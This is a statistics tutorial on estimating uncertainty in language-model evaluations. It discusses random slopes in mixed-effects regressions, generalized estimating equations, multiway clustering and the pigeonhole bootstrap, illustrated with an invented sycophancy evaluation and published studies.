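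They recommend the framework especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since agentic tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each. Their example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four language models. The full dataset has 11,650 attempts, but only about ten per task for each language model at a given setting. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial regression fits such data poorly, so they also fitted a beta-binomial regression, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a distribution around the predicted rate.

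They chose between the regressions using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a regression would predict new data and penalises flexibility. The beta-binomial version did better than both the binomial version and one without any effect of reasoning effort. Sycophancy may be similarly all-or-nothing. In the invented evaluation, adding the term `(1 | item:persona:llm)` would do much the same job as the beta-binomial, by letting each combination of prompt and language model have its own rate.

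*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), another study with few tasks, also used its data to choose between two regressions. One estimated the effect of AI help separately for each of five tasks, and the other partially pooled the estimates across tasks. Cross-validation, which tests how well a regression predicts observations left out of the fit, selected the partially pooled version.

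*HiBayES* is less convincing in treating two language models as equivalent if the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. Suppose language model A has an interval of 18% to 22%, and B, with few responses, has one of 5% to 45%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although B's rate could be twice A's. A better method is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference and check whether it lies within a margin that the evaluator considers negligible.

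### Checking the assumptions

The regression assumes that the random effects are normally distributed on the logit scale. Simulating new data from the fitted regression and comparing them with the real responses is a better check of this than a histogram of the estimated item effects, where shrinkage can hide unusual items. With the invented variances, the regression predicts that about 1,000 of the 2,000 combinations of prompt and language model without the instruction will produce no agreement in five repeats, and about 40 will produce agreement every time. If the real counts were 1,300 and 200, the average rate could still be 20%, but the responses would be far more all-or-nothing than the regression predicts. The evaluator could then add the three-way term or look for a distinct group of items, such as the epidemiology questions in the medical study.

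The logit link assumes that effects add up on the logit scale. To check this, the evaluator can sort the responses by predicted probability, divide them into groups and compare each group's predicted rate with its observed rate. A consistent gap at the high or low end suggests that a different link would fit better or that the model is missing an interaction. Analysts sometimes avoid the link by fitting a linear regression to the 0-or-1 scores. Mandujano Reyes did this, and advises confirming the result with a logistic regression or a rank-based test.

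The levels of each random factor must also be independent of one another, apart from any grouping that the regression includes. The evaluator can check this by seeing whether the estimated effects of language models from the same developer cluster together. For groups of related questions, Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing the regression's standard error with a clustered one. A large gap is a sign that the questions within a group are not exchangeable.

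Finally, the software may return an estimate at the limit of its possible range, such as a variance of zero or a correlation of −1. When Mandujano Reyes simulated questions that only weakly resembled others in their group, the regression sometimes estimated the group variance as exactly zero. In the small example from Baayen and colleagues, the estimated correlation between two of the random effects was −1.00, although the value built into the data was −0.71. Such estimates usually mean that the data contain too little information, so an evaluator with five language models should not read an estimated variance of zero as evidence that language models behave alike.

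## Should the regression include every random slope the design allows?

A random intercept lets the false claims differ in how often language models accept them. Letting the instruction to correct errors work better on some claims than on others also requires a random slope. Psycholinguists have argued since 2013 over how many slopes a regression needs. Leaving one out can make a chance difference look significant, while adding too many can hide a real effect or prevent the software from fitting the regression.

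### What a missing slope costs

Suppose the instruction lowers the average rate of agreement by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 10%, but its effect varies, with a variance of 0.004 across items, 0.001 across personas and 0.002 across language models. The standard deviations are about 6, 3 and 4.5 points. For 95% of claims, the effect then lies between a fall of 22 points and a rise of 2. If repeats are equally noisy in both conditions, the variance of the estimated average effect is:

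0.004/40 + 0.001/10 + 0.002/5 + 2 × 0.116/10,000 = 0.000623

The standard error is 0.025, but a linear regression with random intercepts alone would give about 0.005. That regression has no term for differences in the instruction's effect, so they end up in the residual, which it averages over 20,000 responses as if they were all independent. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that the residual of its own intercepts-only regression contains interactions as well as noise between repeats.

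A fall of 10 points is significant with either standard error. But if the instruction had no effect on average, the intercepts-only regression would still give a significant result about 70% of the time, or about 90% with 50 repeats instead of five.

Even with the standard error of 0.025, a 95% interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, because most of the variance comes from only five language models. Mandujano Reyes recommends the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger correction, which replaces the normal distribution with a wider one. Satterthwaite's formula gives about 9 degrees of freedom here and a multiplier of about 2.25, so the interval for the fall runs from 4.4 to 15.6 points.

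In lme4, the term `(1 + instruction | item)` gives each item its own intercept and slope. It adds three parameters: the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes and the correlation between them. An effect can have a random slope for a factor if each level of the factor appears in both conditions, with more than one response in each. The invented evaluation meets this requirement for items, personas and language models and, because it has repeats, for every combination of them, down to a single prompt answered by a single language model. Maximal random effects would therefore require seven terms with three parameters each, for a total of 21.

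A logistic regression needs random slopes less often than these figures suggest, because an equal shift on the logit scale already produces unequal changes in the rate. With the coefficients from the earlier example, the instruction lowers agreement from 29% to 13% for a convincing claim and from 4% to 2% for an unconvincing one. Random slopes account only for variation in the logit shift itself.

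Missing random slopes are easy to find in current work. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares accuracy on the same questions in English and in another language. Its regression has random intercepts for questions and languages, and it lets the effect of model size vary between families of language models, but it has no random slope for the effect of switching from English. If switching lowers accuracy more in some languages than in others, as seems likely, the interval around the average effect is too narrow.

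### The case for maximal random effects

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, showed by simulation how serious the problem can be. Each simulated experiment had 24 participants, 12 or 24 items and one treatment with two levels. Every participant met both levels. In half of the simulations each item also appeared at both levels, as in the invented evaluation, and in the other half each item appeared at only one. Barr and colleagues drew the variances of the intercepts and slopes at random from the same range and generated 100,000 datasets for each version of the design, with and without a true effect. These are the results when items appeared at both levels:

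| Analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items | Corrected power, 24 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| Maximal random effects | 5.9% | 5.6% | 59.1% |
| Min-F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% | 51.2% |
| F1, which ignores differences between items | 17.6% | 13.9% | 50.6% |

Power is the chance of detecting a true effect. The corrected figure uses a stricter threshold for any method that produces too many false positives. The intercepts-only regression's uncorrected power is 93.5%, but most of its advantage comes from producing too many significant results. It also produced more false positives than F1, an analysis that psycholinguists had considered inadequate since the 1970s. When each item appeared at only one level, its false-positive rate was lower, at 10% to 11%.

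The figure of almost 50% rests on the strong assumption that slopes vary as much as intercepts, but the false positive rate rose quickly even when slopes varied little. Barr and colleagues advised researchers testing a hypothesis to "keep it maximal". Of 20 then-recent papers in the *Journal of Memory and Language* that used mixed-effects regressions, only three had maximal random effects, six had intercepts alone and another six did not describe their random effects. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* likewise recommends random slopes as standard practice in ecology, where they are uncommon.

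Barr and colleagues allow exceptions to the maximal regression. If the software cannot fit it, they suggest first removing the correlations between random effects and keeping the random slope for the effect under test. They think control variables probably do not need random slopes, but they base this on only a few informal simulations. They also acknowledge that maximal regressions are harder to fit to yes-or-no outcomes, where using the data to choose the slopes may be more justifiable.

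### Slopes for interactions

An evaluator may also want to know whether the instruction works less well on medical claims than on geographical ones, which is an interaction between the condition and the subject of the claim. Testing this interaction requires an item slope for condition if each item appears in every condition. No item can have a slope for subject, because each claim has only one subject.

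*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) showed that the random slopes needed to test an interaction depend on which of its factors vary within each sampled unit. The regression should include a slope for the highest-order combination of those factors. Only the instruction varies within an item, so the regression needs an item slope for the instruction. Each persona and each language model appears with both subjects in both conditions, so the regression also needs persona and model slopes for the interaction itself.

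In simulations, the rate of false positives depended more on which slopes the regression contained than on how many. In a design like this, leaving out the required slope produced false positives 17% of the time with four responses per unit and condition, 27% with eight and 40% with 16, while the maximal regression stayed at about 6%. In a design with three factors and 16 responses, a regression with every slope except the required one produced false positives 24% of the time, compared with 20% for a regression with no slopes. A regression with only the required slope did about as well as the maximal one.

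### The case for fewer slopes

In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) objected that maximal regressions often have more parameters than the data can support. If an experiment has three two-level factors that all vary within participants and items, the maximal regression has eight random effects for each participant and eight for each item. Each set of eight has 36 variances and correlations (8 × 9/2), which makes 72 in all.

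Their main example was an experiment that Barr had co-authored, with 56 participants and 32 items. The software took 39,004 steps to fit the maximal regression, and the estimates looked reasonable. Bates and colleagues then applied a principal component analysis, which counts the independent directions in which the estimated random effects vary. The eight random effects for participants varied in only four directions, and the eight for items in only five. The regression was therefore too complex for the data, even though the software had reported a solution.

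One recommended approach is to start with the maximal regression and reduce it in steps. The analyst uses a component analysis to see how many dimensions the data support, removes the slopes for the most complex interactions, and tests whether setting the correlations to zero worsens the fit. The analyst then tests the remaining variances one at a time and can try restoring correlations. In one example, this left the two intercepts, one item slope and the correlation between that slope and the item intercept. The reduced regression was easier to interpret, but it led to the same conclusions about the experimental effects as the maximal one.

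Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, tested whether including every random slope reduces power. They simulated 50 participants responding to 20 items in two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds. When the effect did not vary between participants or items, the maximal regression detected the difference 36.4% of the time, and the regression with only random intercepts detected it 45.5% of the time.

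The maximal regression was stricter, however, producing false positives 3.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the intercepts-only one. If the intercepts-only test had used a threshold that lowered its false positive rate to 3.0%, its power would have been about 37%. Nearly all of the loss of power therefore came from the maximal regression being stricter than the researcher intended. That loss matters to someone who wants a 5% test, but it is a much smaller problem than a false positive rate of 50%.

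Matuschek and colleagues started from the maximal regression and simplified it until a further step would have significantly worsened the fit, at a lenient threshold of 0.2. When the slopes varied little, this procedure gave more power than the maximal regression with a similar rate of false positives. When the slopes varied a lot, it almost always kept them. They did not recommend leaving out slopes by default. Barr and colleagues had also found that backward selection worked reasonably well, but that it was unsafe to start with only intercepts and add slopes in an arbitrary order, stopping at the first one that was not significant.

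Both sides reject intercepts-only regressions when slopes vary substantially, and both accept simplification under some conditions. They disagree mainly about whether to choose the random slopes based on the design or the data. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, an experiment on understanding accented speech, describes these two approaches as psycholinguists' main philosophies of random slopes and says that including all the intercepts is uncontroversial.

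### What a failed fit means

Software fits a mixed-effects regression by adjusting the estimates step by step until they stop improving. If they never settle, the fit has failed to converge. Many researchers then remove random slopes because they assume the regression was too complex. Two sets of simulations suggest that this assumption holds for some data but not for others.

Park, Cardwell and Yu (2020), in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, simulated balanced experiments with continuous outcomes. Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, simulated continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, and every slope in their data was real. All the failure rates below are for maximal regressions fitted with lme4.

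| Simulated data | Are the slopes real? | Failed fits | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous, balanced, three predictors | No | 95.4% | Park and colleagues |
| Continuous, balanced, three predictors | Yes | 4.5% | Park and colleagues |
| Yes or no, nearly balanced, one predictor | Yes | 7% | Eager and Roy |
| Continuous, unbalanced, two predictors | Yes | 14% | Eager and Roy |
| Yes or no, unbalanced, two predictors | Yes | 82% | Eager and Roy |

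A failed fit is good evidence that the regression has too many terms when the data are balanced and continuous, but almost none when they are unbalanced and yes-or-no, because most fits to such data fail even when the regression is exactly right. The component analysis was no more reliable on unbalanced yes-or-no data. It indicated that the regression was too complex in 173 of the 177 datasets that lme4 could fit, although every slope was real. An analyst who followed it would have removed real slopes and risked the false positives that Barr and colleagues described.

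The invented evaluation lies between these cases. Its outcome is yes or no, but its design is balanced unless some language models refuse to answer. It also has far more data for each level. Each item has 500 responses across the two conditions, whereas Eager and Roy simulated 20 to 30 per participant.

Removing only the correlations is often enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations, regressions with slopes but no correlations failed at most 2.3% of the time. However, the results then depend on how the analyst codes the condition. If "instruction" is 0 when absent and 1 when present, a regression without correlations forces items to differ at least as much with the instruction as without it. That is implausible if the instruction brings the most convincing claims closer to the rest. If the conditions are coded as −0.5 and +0.5, the regression forces items to differ equally in both conditions.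 Barr and colleagues found that this coding generally worked better.

A Bayesian fit is the other main alternative to removing slopes. Eager and Roy fitted the same unbalanced yes-or-no data with mild priors and had almost no failures. Even when lme4 converged, it estimated the experimental effects less accurately than the Bayesian fits did. Bates and colleagues caution that a Bayesian model can also be too complex for its data. Fitting it will usually still produce an answer, but the posterior for a poorly measured variance may be little different from the prior.

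Bayesian tests also need a suitable null hypothesis. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* distinguishes a balanced comparison, in which both hypotheses allow the effect to vary between participants, from a strict one, in which the null hypothesis excludes both the average effect and its variation. An instruction that helps on half of the claims and hurts equally on the other half would count as evidence against the strict null, although its average effect is zero, so an evaluator asking about the average effect needs the balanced comparison.

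### Checks that cannot find the problem

Researchers sometimes test whether dropping a random slope was safe, but the test has to include the variation that the slope would have modelled. *The pleasure of effort* used participant intercepts only, because regressions with a slope for task difficulty often failed. A simulation of 5,000 datasets gave false positive rates of 5.2% to 5.5%. However, the simulation replaced the outcomes with random numbers from a normal distribution, so difficulty could not affect some participants more than others, and an intercepts-only regression is valid for such data. A useful check would simulate an effect of difficulty that varies between participants but averages zero.

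Model selection has a similar weakness if every candidate model omits the slope that matters. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which studies how language models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups, compared three sets of random effects. The first had intercepts for dilemmas, the second also let the effect of repeated presentation vary between dilemmas, and the third had intercepts for dilemmas and repetitions. None let the effect of the group variable vary between dilemmas, so the selected model could not have included that slope, whatever the selection criterion.

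### Rare behaviours and separation

Many fits fail for reasons unrelated to the number of slopes. Suppose language model B never agrees with a false claim in its 2,000 responses with the instruction. Its estimated logit has no finite value, because lowering the estimate always improves the fit slightly. Statisticians call it quasi-separation when one level of a predictor has only one kind of outcome. Under complete separation, the predictor determines every outcome. The software may fail, or it may report an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error.

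This happens easily when a behaviour is rare. If B's true rate were 0.1% and its responses were independent, it would have about a 14% chance of never agreeing in 2,000 responses. A large dataset does little to prevent the problem. Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2018) found it in an experiment with 15,360 responses, reported in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*.

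Kimball and colleagues give three reasons not to simplify a regression until it converges. The analyst ends up with the version that is easiest to compute, which may not describe the data best. Trying many versions also allows cherry-picking, and the analyst can't fully register the analysis in advance. They recommend priors under which very large effects are unlikely but possible. They consider logits beyond ±5 improbable, which suits experiments on language. But a logit of −5 is a rate of 0.7%, and a safety evaluator may care about one harmful response in 10,000, which is a logit of about −9. The prior for the overall rate should then extend much lower.

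The prior for the slopes matters too. In the invented evaluation, a standard deviation of 4.5 points between language models corresponds to roughly 0.35 on the logit scale. HiBayES often uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for differences between groups, which puts less than 0.1% of its probability above that value. Data from only five language models would do little to overcome such a prior, so the regression would give much the same results as one without the slope.

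### Many repeats, few language models

Matuschek and colleagues were concerned with slopes that are real but barely detectable. Repeats make such slopes easier to detect in language-model evaluations. With five repeats, the noise in each item's estimated effect has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while the true effects vary across items with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. With 50 repeats, the noise falls to 1.0 point. A sensible selection procedure would then keep the item slope almost every time, and both sides of the debate would fit much the same regression.

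Including unnecessary slopes would also do little harm. If the instruction's effect did not vary at all, an effect of about 0.9 points would be significant in an intercepts-only regression. In a very cautious test, based only on the five language models' average effects, the effect would have to be about 1.3 points to be significant. Few evaluators would change a decision over an effect of that size.

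More repeats cannot do the same for the slope across language models, because there are still only five models. An estimated standard deviation of 4.5 points between models would have a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 12.9 points. Depending on the true value, the standard error of the average effect could be from 0.019 to 0.059. Maximal random effects include this uncertainty in principle, but five models are too few to estimate its size precisely.

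This is another reason to treat the language models as fixed in the main analysis. The regression then estimates a separate effect for each one, and the standard error of their average is 0.015. Barr's rule still applies. To test whether the instruction works better on A than on B, the regression needs slopes for the combinations of item and language model, and of persona and language model:

```
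agrees ~ instruction * llm
         + (1 + instruction || item) + (1 + instruction || persona)
         + (1 + instruction || item:llm)
         + (1 + instruction || persona:llm)
         + (1 | item:persona)
```

The double bar removes the correlations. In lme4 it works properly only if the instruction is a numeric variable, such as −0.5 and +0.5.

This regression omits the slope for the 400 combinations of item and persona. A slope variance of 0.002 across them would add only 0.002/400 to the variance of the average effect and raise its standard error from 0.0149 to 0.0151. The same variance across ten personas would add 40 times as much. If an evaluator has to simplify the regression, slopes for factors with hundreds of levels are usually the safest to remove.

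### Two recent applications

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions. Hardy fitted six regressions to predict the language models' agreement with human graders, using the same predictors but increasingly elaborate random effects, and then refitted the last one with Bayesian methods. The predictors included the language model's size and whether it was decoder-only, generating text one piece at a time as chatbots do, or contained an encoder, which reads the whole text at once.

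| Random effects | Decoder-only | Larger size | AIC (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercepts for questions and whole implementations | −0.33 | −0.07 | −322.5 |
| Separate intercepts for question, study, language model and training method | −0.46 (not significant) | +0.07 | −680.5 |
| The same, plus all two-way combinations | −0.40 (not significant) | +0.05 | −939.6 |
| Question effects that vary by study, language model and training method | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.06 | −797.9 |
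| The same, Bayesian | −0.37 (interval excludes zero) | +0.06 | not reported |

Hardy concludes that maximal random effects change the interpretation of the results, and the coefficients do change. Larger language models appear to score worse in the first regression and better in the later ones. But this reversal came from separating the study, the language model and the training method, before any random slopes were added. In every version, language models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, by about the same amount.

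The result for decoder-only models is less secure. With identical random effects, the disadvantage was small and non-significant in the ordinary fit but large in the Bayesian fit, and the paper made the large estimate its headline result. The maximal version has 165 variances and correlations, about one for every five results, so the method of estimation unsurprisingly matters. The AIC, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, favoured the version with two-way combinations, in which the disadvantage was not significant. Hardy sensibly advises readers to rely on the direction of the coefficients and not on their size, but for this predictor even the evidence for a difference depends on the choice of regression.

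*DEPART* was more selective in modelling the accuracy of seven language models across 15 benchmarks and more than 60 human languages. It left out the three-way combination of language model, benchmark and language, as Barr and colleagues would, because the design gave only one score for each combination.

*DEPART* included one random slope, which let the effect of tokenizer fertility (the average number of pieces a model splits each word into) vary by language model. Averaged over the seven models, fertility had no clear effect on reasoning scores. The slope still accounted for 12.1% of the variance, because splitting words harmed some language models much more than others. Without the slope, fertility would have appeared not to matter. Similarly, a safety instruction with an average effect near zero could improve some language models and make others worse.

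*DEPART* gives weaker reasons for omitting the other slopes. It argues that the remaining predictors describe only the human language, so a separate slope for each language model would imply that each "has its own typology". But two language models can respond differently to the same feature of a language, for instance because one was trained on more text in rare languages. The argument also does not apply to the paper's most important predictor, the similarity between a language model's internal representations of a language and of English, which differs between models. A better reason is that the extra slopes did not improve predictions in pilot tests. With seven language models, though, such tests could easily miss real variation, and *DEPART* acknowledges that its prior pulls the slopes it does estimate strongly towards the average.

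### A procedure to fix before seeing the data

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing down the regression, and the permitted ways of simplifying it, before collecting any responses.

1. State which effect the evaluation will test and which factors are random. With five language models, treat them as fixed and plan to report five separate effects.
2. Include a slope for the tested effect for every random factor whose levels appear in both conditions. Use Barr's rule for any interaction that the evaluation will test.
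3. Simulate data in which the average effect is zero but varies between items and personas. Fit the planned regression many times, and check that it converges and gives false positives about 5% of the time.
4. Set the order of simplification in case the real fit fails. Look for coding errors and empty cells first, then remove the correlations, then the slopes for control variables and for combinations with hundreds of levels. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in many laboratories, similarly removed the theoretically least important terms first.
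5. If the regression still fails, switch to a Bayesian fit with priors chosen in advance. Do not remove the slope for the tested effect. If a condition produces no agreement at all, report the raw counts and repeat the analysis with a wider prior.
6. Report every term removed and what its removal assumes. Without the persona slope, for example, the analysis assumes that the instruction works equally well for every user. If the fuller and simpler regressions lead to different conclusions, report both and treat the question as open.

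## How can uncertainty be estimated without a mixed-effects regression?

A mixed-effects regression gives a sound standard error only if the analyst includes the right random effects, which is why psycholinguists argue over which random slopes to include. Several other methods don't require the analyst to specify random effects. Instead, the analyst takes an average or fits an ordinary regression, then calculates the standard error from how similar responses are when they share an item, a persona or a language model.

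### Generalized estimating equations

Biostatisticians often use GEE, which Liang and Zeger introduced in 1986 for studies that measure the same people repeatedly. The method finds the coefficients that solve this equation:

Σ D′V⁻¹(y − μ) = 0

The sum is over clusters, such as the 40 items. Within a cluster, y contains the 0-or-1 responses and μ contains the agreement rates the regression predicts for them. D describes how much each prediction changes when a coefficient changes. V combines the variances of the responses with the working correlation, which is the analyst's guess about how the responses are correlated.

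The simplest guess is that the responses are independent. Solving the equation for a logistic regression that contains only the condition then makes the predicted rates match the observed ones. If agreement is 20% without the instruction and 10% with it, the intercept is −1.39 and the instruction's coefficient is −0.81. Another common guess is that every pair of responses in a cluster has the same correlation, which is called an exchangeable working correlation. If some items have more responses than others, this guess gives each response to those items less weight, because a further response to the same item adds little information. In a balanced evaluation like the invented one, both guesses produce the same coefficients.

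A wrong guess makes the estimates less precise but does not invalidate their standard errors. Miglioretti and Heagerty (2003), in *Marginal Modeling of Multilevel Binary Data with Time-Varying Covariates*, note that GEE is efficient only when the working correlation is close to the true one. The standard errors come from a separate formula, the sandwich variance:

variance of the coefficients = A⁻¹BA⁻¹

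A measures how precisely the equation determines the coefficients. B sums the weighted products of the residuals (the observed responses minus the predicted rates) for every pair of responses in the same cluster, much as Miller's clustered standard error does with scores. Because B uses the similarity found in the data, the standard error remains valid even when the working correlation is wrong, provided that the regression describes the average rates correctly and there are many independent clusters.

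GEE also needs any missing responses to be missing completely at random. If language model A refuses to answer the most convincing claims, its agreement rate will look too low. A mixed-effects regression can partly adjust for this because it estimates how convincing each claim is.

### Adding and subtracting clusters

A fully crossed evaluation has no independent clusters, because responses to different items share personas and language models. Merging the clusters that share a persona or language model would put all 10,000 responses in one cluster.

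Miglioretti and Heagerty (2007), in *Marginal Modeling of Nonnested Multilevel Data using Standard Software*, solve the problem by changing which pairs count towards B. With items and language models, B should include every pair of responses that share an item or a language model. Adding the pairs that share an item to the pairs that share a language model counts some pairs twice, so the analyst subtracts those that share both. This takes three ordinary GEE fits with an independent working correlation. The coefficients are the same in all three, and the variances combine as follows:

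variance = V(clustered on item) + V(clustered on language model) − V(clustered on item × language model)

With three factors, the analyst adds the three single-factor variances, subtracts the three variances for pairs of factors and adds back the variance for all three together. The table applies this to the overall rate in the invented evaluation. The figures are averages over many hypothetical runs, and each includes a standard correction factor, G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters.

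| Cluster on | Clusters | Variance | Add or subtract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | 40 | 0.0005666 | Add |
| Persona | 10 | 0.0004566 | Add |
| Language model | 5 | 0.0013016 | Add |
| Item × persona | 400 | 0.0000803 | Subtract |
| Item × language model | 200 | 0.0001855 | Subtract |
| Persona × language model | 50 | 0.0002280 | Subtract |
| Item × persona × language model | 2,000 | 0.0000325 | Add |
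| Total | | 0.0018635 | |

The standard error is the square root of the total, or 0.043. That is much closer to the true value of 0.047 than the 0.024 from clustering on items alone. It is still too low because the method compares each response with the evaluation's own average, which is partly based on the same five language models. Without the G/(G − 1) correction, the standard error would be 0.039.

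Clustering on only one factor can make confidence intervals unreliable for the effects of another. Miglioretti and Heagerty simulated patients grouped by 30 healthcare providers and 50 neighbourhoods. When they clustered on providers alone, the 95% interval for a neighbourhood characteristic contained the true value only 44% of the time. Clustering on both raised this to 94%. They also analysed 62,226 mammograms read by 169 radiologists at 56 facilities. When they treated the mammograms as independent, the odds that a positive result was correct were significantly lower at facilities with few rural patients than at mostly rural ones, with an interval for the odds ratio from 0.64 to 0.97. Clustering on women, radiologists and facilities widened the interval to between 0.54 and 1.15, so the difference was no longer significant.

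Economists call the method multiway clustering. In *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011), Cameron, Gelbach and Miller independently derived the same formula and showed that it also works for linear, logit and probit regressions. In one test, they invented a law, assigned it at random to US states and years, and estimated its effect on the earnings of 1.36 million women. The true effect was zero, but an analysis without clustering found a significant effect 93% of the time. Clustering on one factor still gave false positives more than 17% of the time, and clustering on both states and years reduced this to 8.9%.

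In R, the `sandwich` package calculates the variance in one line:

```
fit <- glm(agrees ~ instruction, family = binomial, data = responses)
vcovCL(fit, cluster = ~ item + persona + llm)
```

This short regression avoids the problem of random slopes. If the instruction works better on some claims than on others, the residuals for those claims rise or fall together between the two conditions, and the clustered variance includes that variation automatically. However, the method doesn't estimate variance components or the rates for individual items, so the evaluator can't tell which source of variation is responsible for the uncertainty.

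### Too few clusters

Multiway clustering needs many clusters in every dimension, and the smallest dimension matters most. Cameron and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 12.6% instead of 5% with 10 clusters in each of two dimensions. Raising one dimension to 100 clusters only reduced the rate to 9.2%. Miglioretti and Heagerty recommend checking how sensitive the results are whenever a dimension has fewer than 50 clusters. Their correction multiplies each variance by K/(K − p), where K is the number of clusters and p is the number of coefficients.

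Those figures from Cameron and colleagues already include a second correction, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t distribution. The degrees of freedom are one less than the number of clusters in the dimension with the fewest clusters, so five language models give 4 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78. With a standard error of 0.043, the interval for the overall rate in the invented evaluation would run from 8% to 32%. That is wider than the interval of 10.8% to 29.2% based on the true variance components, but its 95% coverage is unreliable, since the method gave too many false positives even with 10 clusters.

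The subtraction can also leave a variance that is negative or far too small. To guard against this with two factors, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, propose calculating the two single-factor standard errors as well as the combined one and using the largest. Leaving out the subtraction also keeps the variance positive, but can make it about twice as large as it should be when responses are correlated only within combinations of the two factors, or not at all.

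MacKinnon and colleagues mainly propose a cluster jackknife, which removes one cluster at a time, refits the regression and measures how much the coefficients change. Miglioretti and Heagerty considered the jackknife awkward for crossed data because there are no independent blocks to remove. MacKinnon and colleagues apply it separately to each factor and to their combination, then add the variance estimates for the two factors and subtract the one for the combination, as before. In simulations with 15 clusters in one dimension and 12 in the other, the usual formula gave too many false positives, especially when cluster sizes varied, while the jackknife's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%.

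The jackknife would not help much with the invented evaluation. When all clusters are the same size, the jackknife variance of an average equals the ordinary cluster-robust variance with the G/(G − 1) correction, so the standard error would still be 0.043. The jackknife becomes useful when refusals or unscorable answers leave some language models with far fewer responses than others.

Other small-sample methods are less developed for crossed data. With one-way clustering, analysts can estimate the degrees of freedom from the data, but MacKinnon and colleagues know of no equivalent for two-way clustering. The wild cluster bootstrap generates new datasets by randomly changing the residuals of whole clusters. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, no existing version can reproduce the correlations in two crossed dimensions.

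An evaluator with five language models can avoid the worst of these problems by treating the models as fixed and clustering only on items and personas. The result then applies only to those five models. The estimated standard error of their average is about 0.031, close to the true value of 0.032. With 9 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 13% to 27%. This interval may also be somewhat too narrow, because ten personas are still few.

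### GEE in a test of a clinical safety prompt

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used generalized estimating equations (GEE) with a fixed set of language models. Four models each answered 300 clinical items twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a safety prompt that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis if there was too little information. A fifth model graded whether each answer was unsafely overconfident. The rate of unsafe answers was 49.3% with the standard prompt and 24.7% with the safety prompt. In a logistic GEE clustered on items, the safety prompt multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by an estimated 0.22.

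A second GEE regression included an interaction between language model and prompt. A joint Wald test, which checks whether all the interaction coefficients could be zero, gave a statistic of 52.2 (p < 0.001), so the prompt's effect differed between language models. The last column below is calculated from the raw rates.

| Language model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, safety prompt | Reduction in points | Odds ratio |
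| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | 0.44 |

The interaction test compares odds ratios, and on that scale GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 responded almost equally. In percentage points, the reduction in unsafe answers was much smaller for Grok because it rarely gave them to begin with. An evaluator who reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

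Afrasyab sensibly recommends reporting a separate effect for each language model. The average reduction was 24.7 points, with an interval from 21.8 to 27.7, about as wide as 1,200 independent pairs of answers would give. That interval is appropriate for a claim about these four language models. If the four were treated as a sample of language models in general, their reductions in the table would give an interval from about 0 to 49 points.

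Clustering also can't account for a factor that has only one level, such as the grader when only one is used. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the average reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7, a far larger difference than the original interval would suggest.

### Resampling a crossed table

The bootstrap avoids variance formulas by creating new datasets from the original one. The analyst draws responses at random with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these results is the standard error.

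Resampling individual rows understates uncertainty in crossed data. Each new dataset from the invented evaluation would contain all 40 items, 10 personas and 5 language models in almost the original proportions, so the variation between datasets would not reflect how results might change with different items, personas or models. The standard error would be 0.004, the same as the naive one. In the Netflix ratings analysed in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, resampling individual ratings understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

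The pigeonhole bootstrap draws the levels of each factor separately. For the invented evaluation, the analyst would:

1. Draw 40 items with replacement from the original 40, and do the same for the 10 personas and the 5 language models.
2. Keep every response whose item, persona and language model were all drawn. If an item comes up twice and a language model three times, that model's responses to that item count six times for each time their persona was drawn.
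3. Calculate the rate of agreement, and repeat the process many times.

In 2000, Peter McCullagh proved that no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of an average over crossed random factors, even with complete, balanced data. The pigeonhole bootstrap usually overestimates this variance slightly. Item and persona averages both contain some noise from individual responses, so redrawing items or personas also reproduces part of that noise. With two factors, the bootstrap counts the noise three times. An analyst could correct this by subtracting twice the variance estimated by the row-by-row bootstrap, but the result might be negative.

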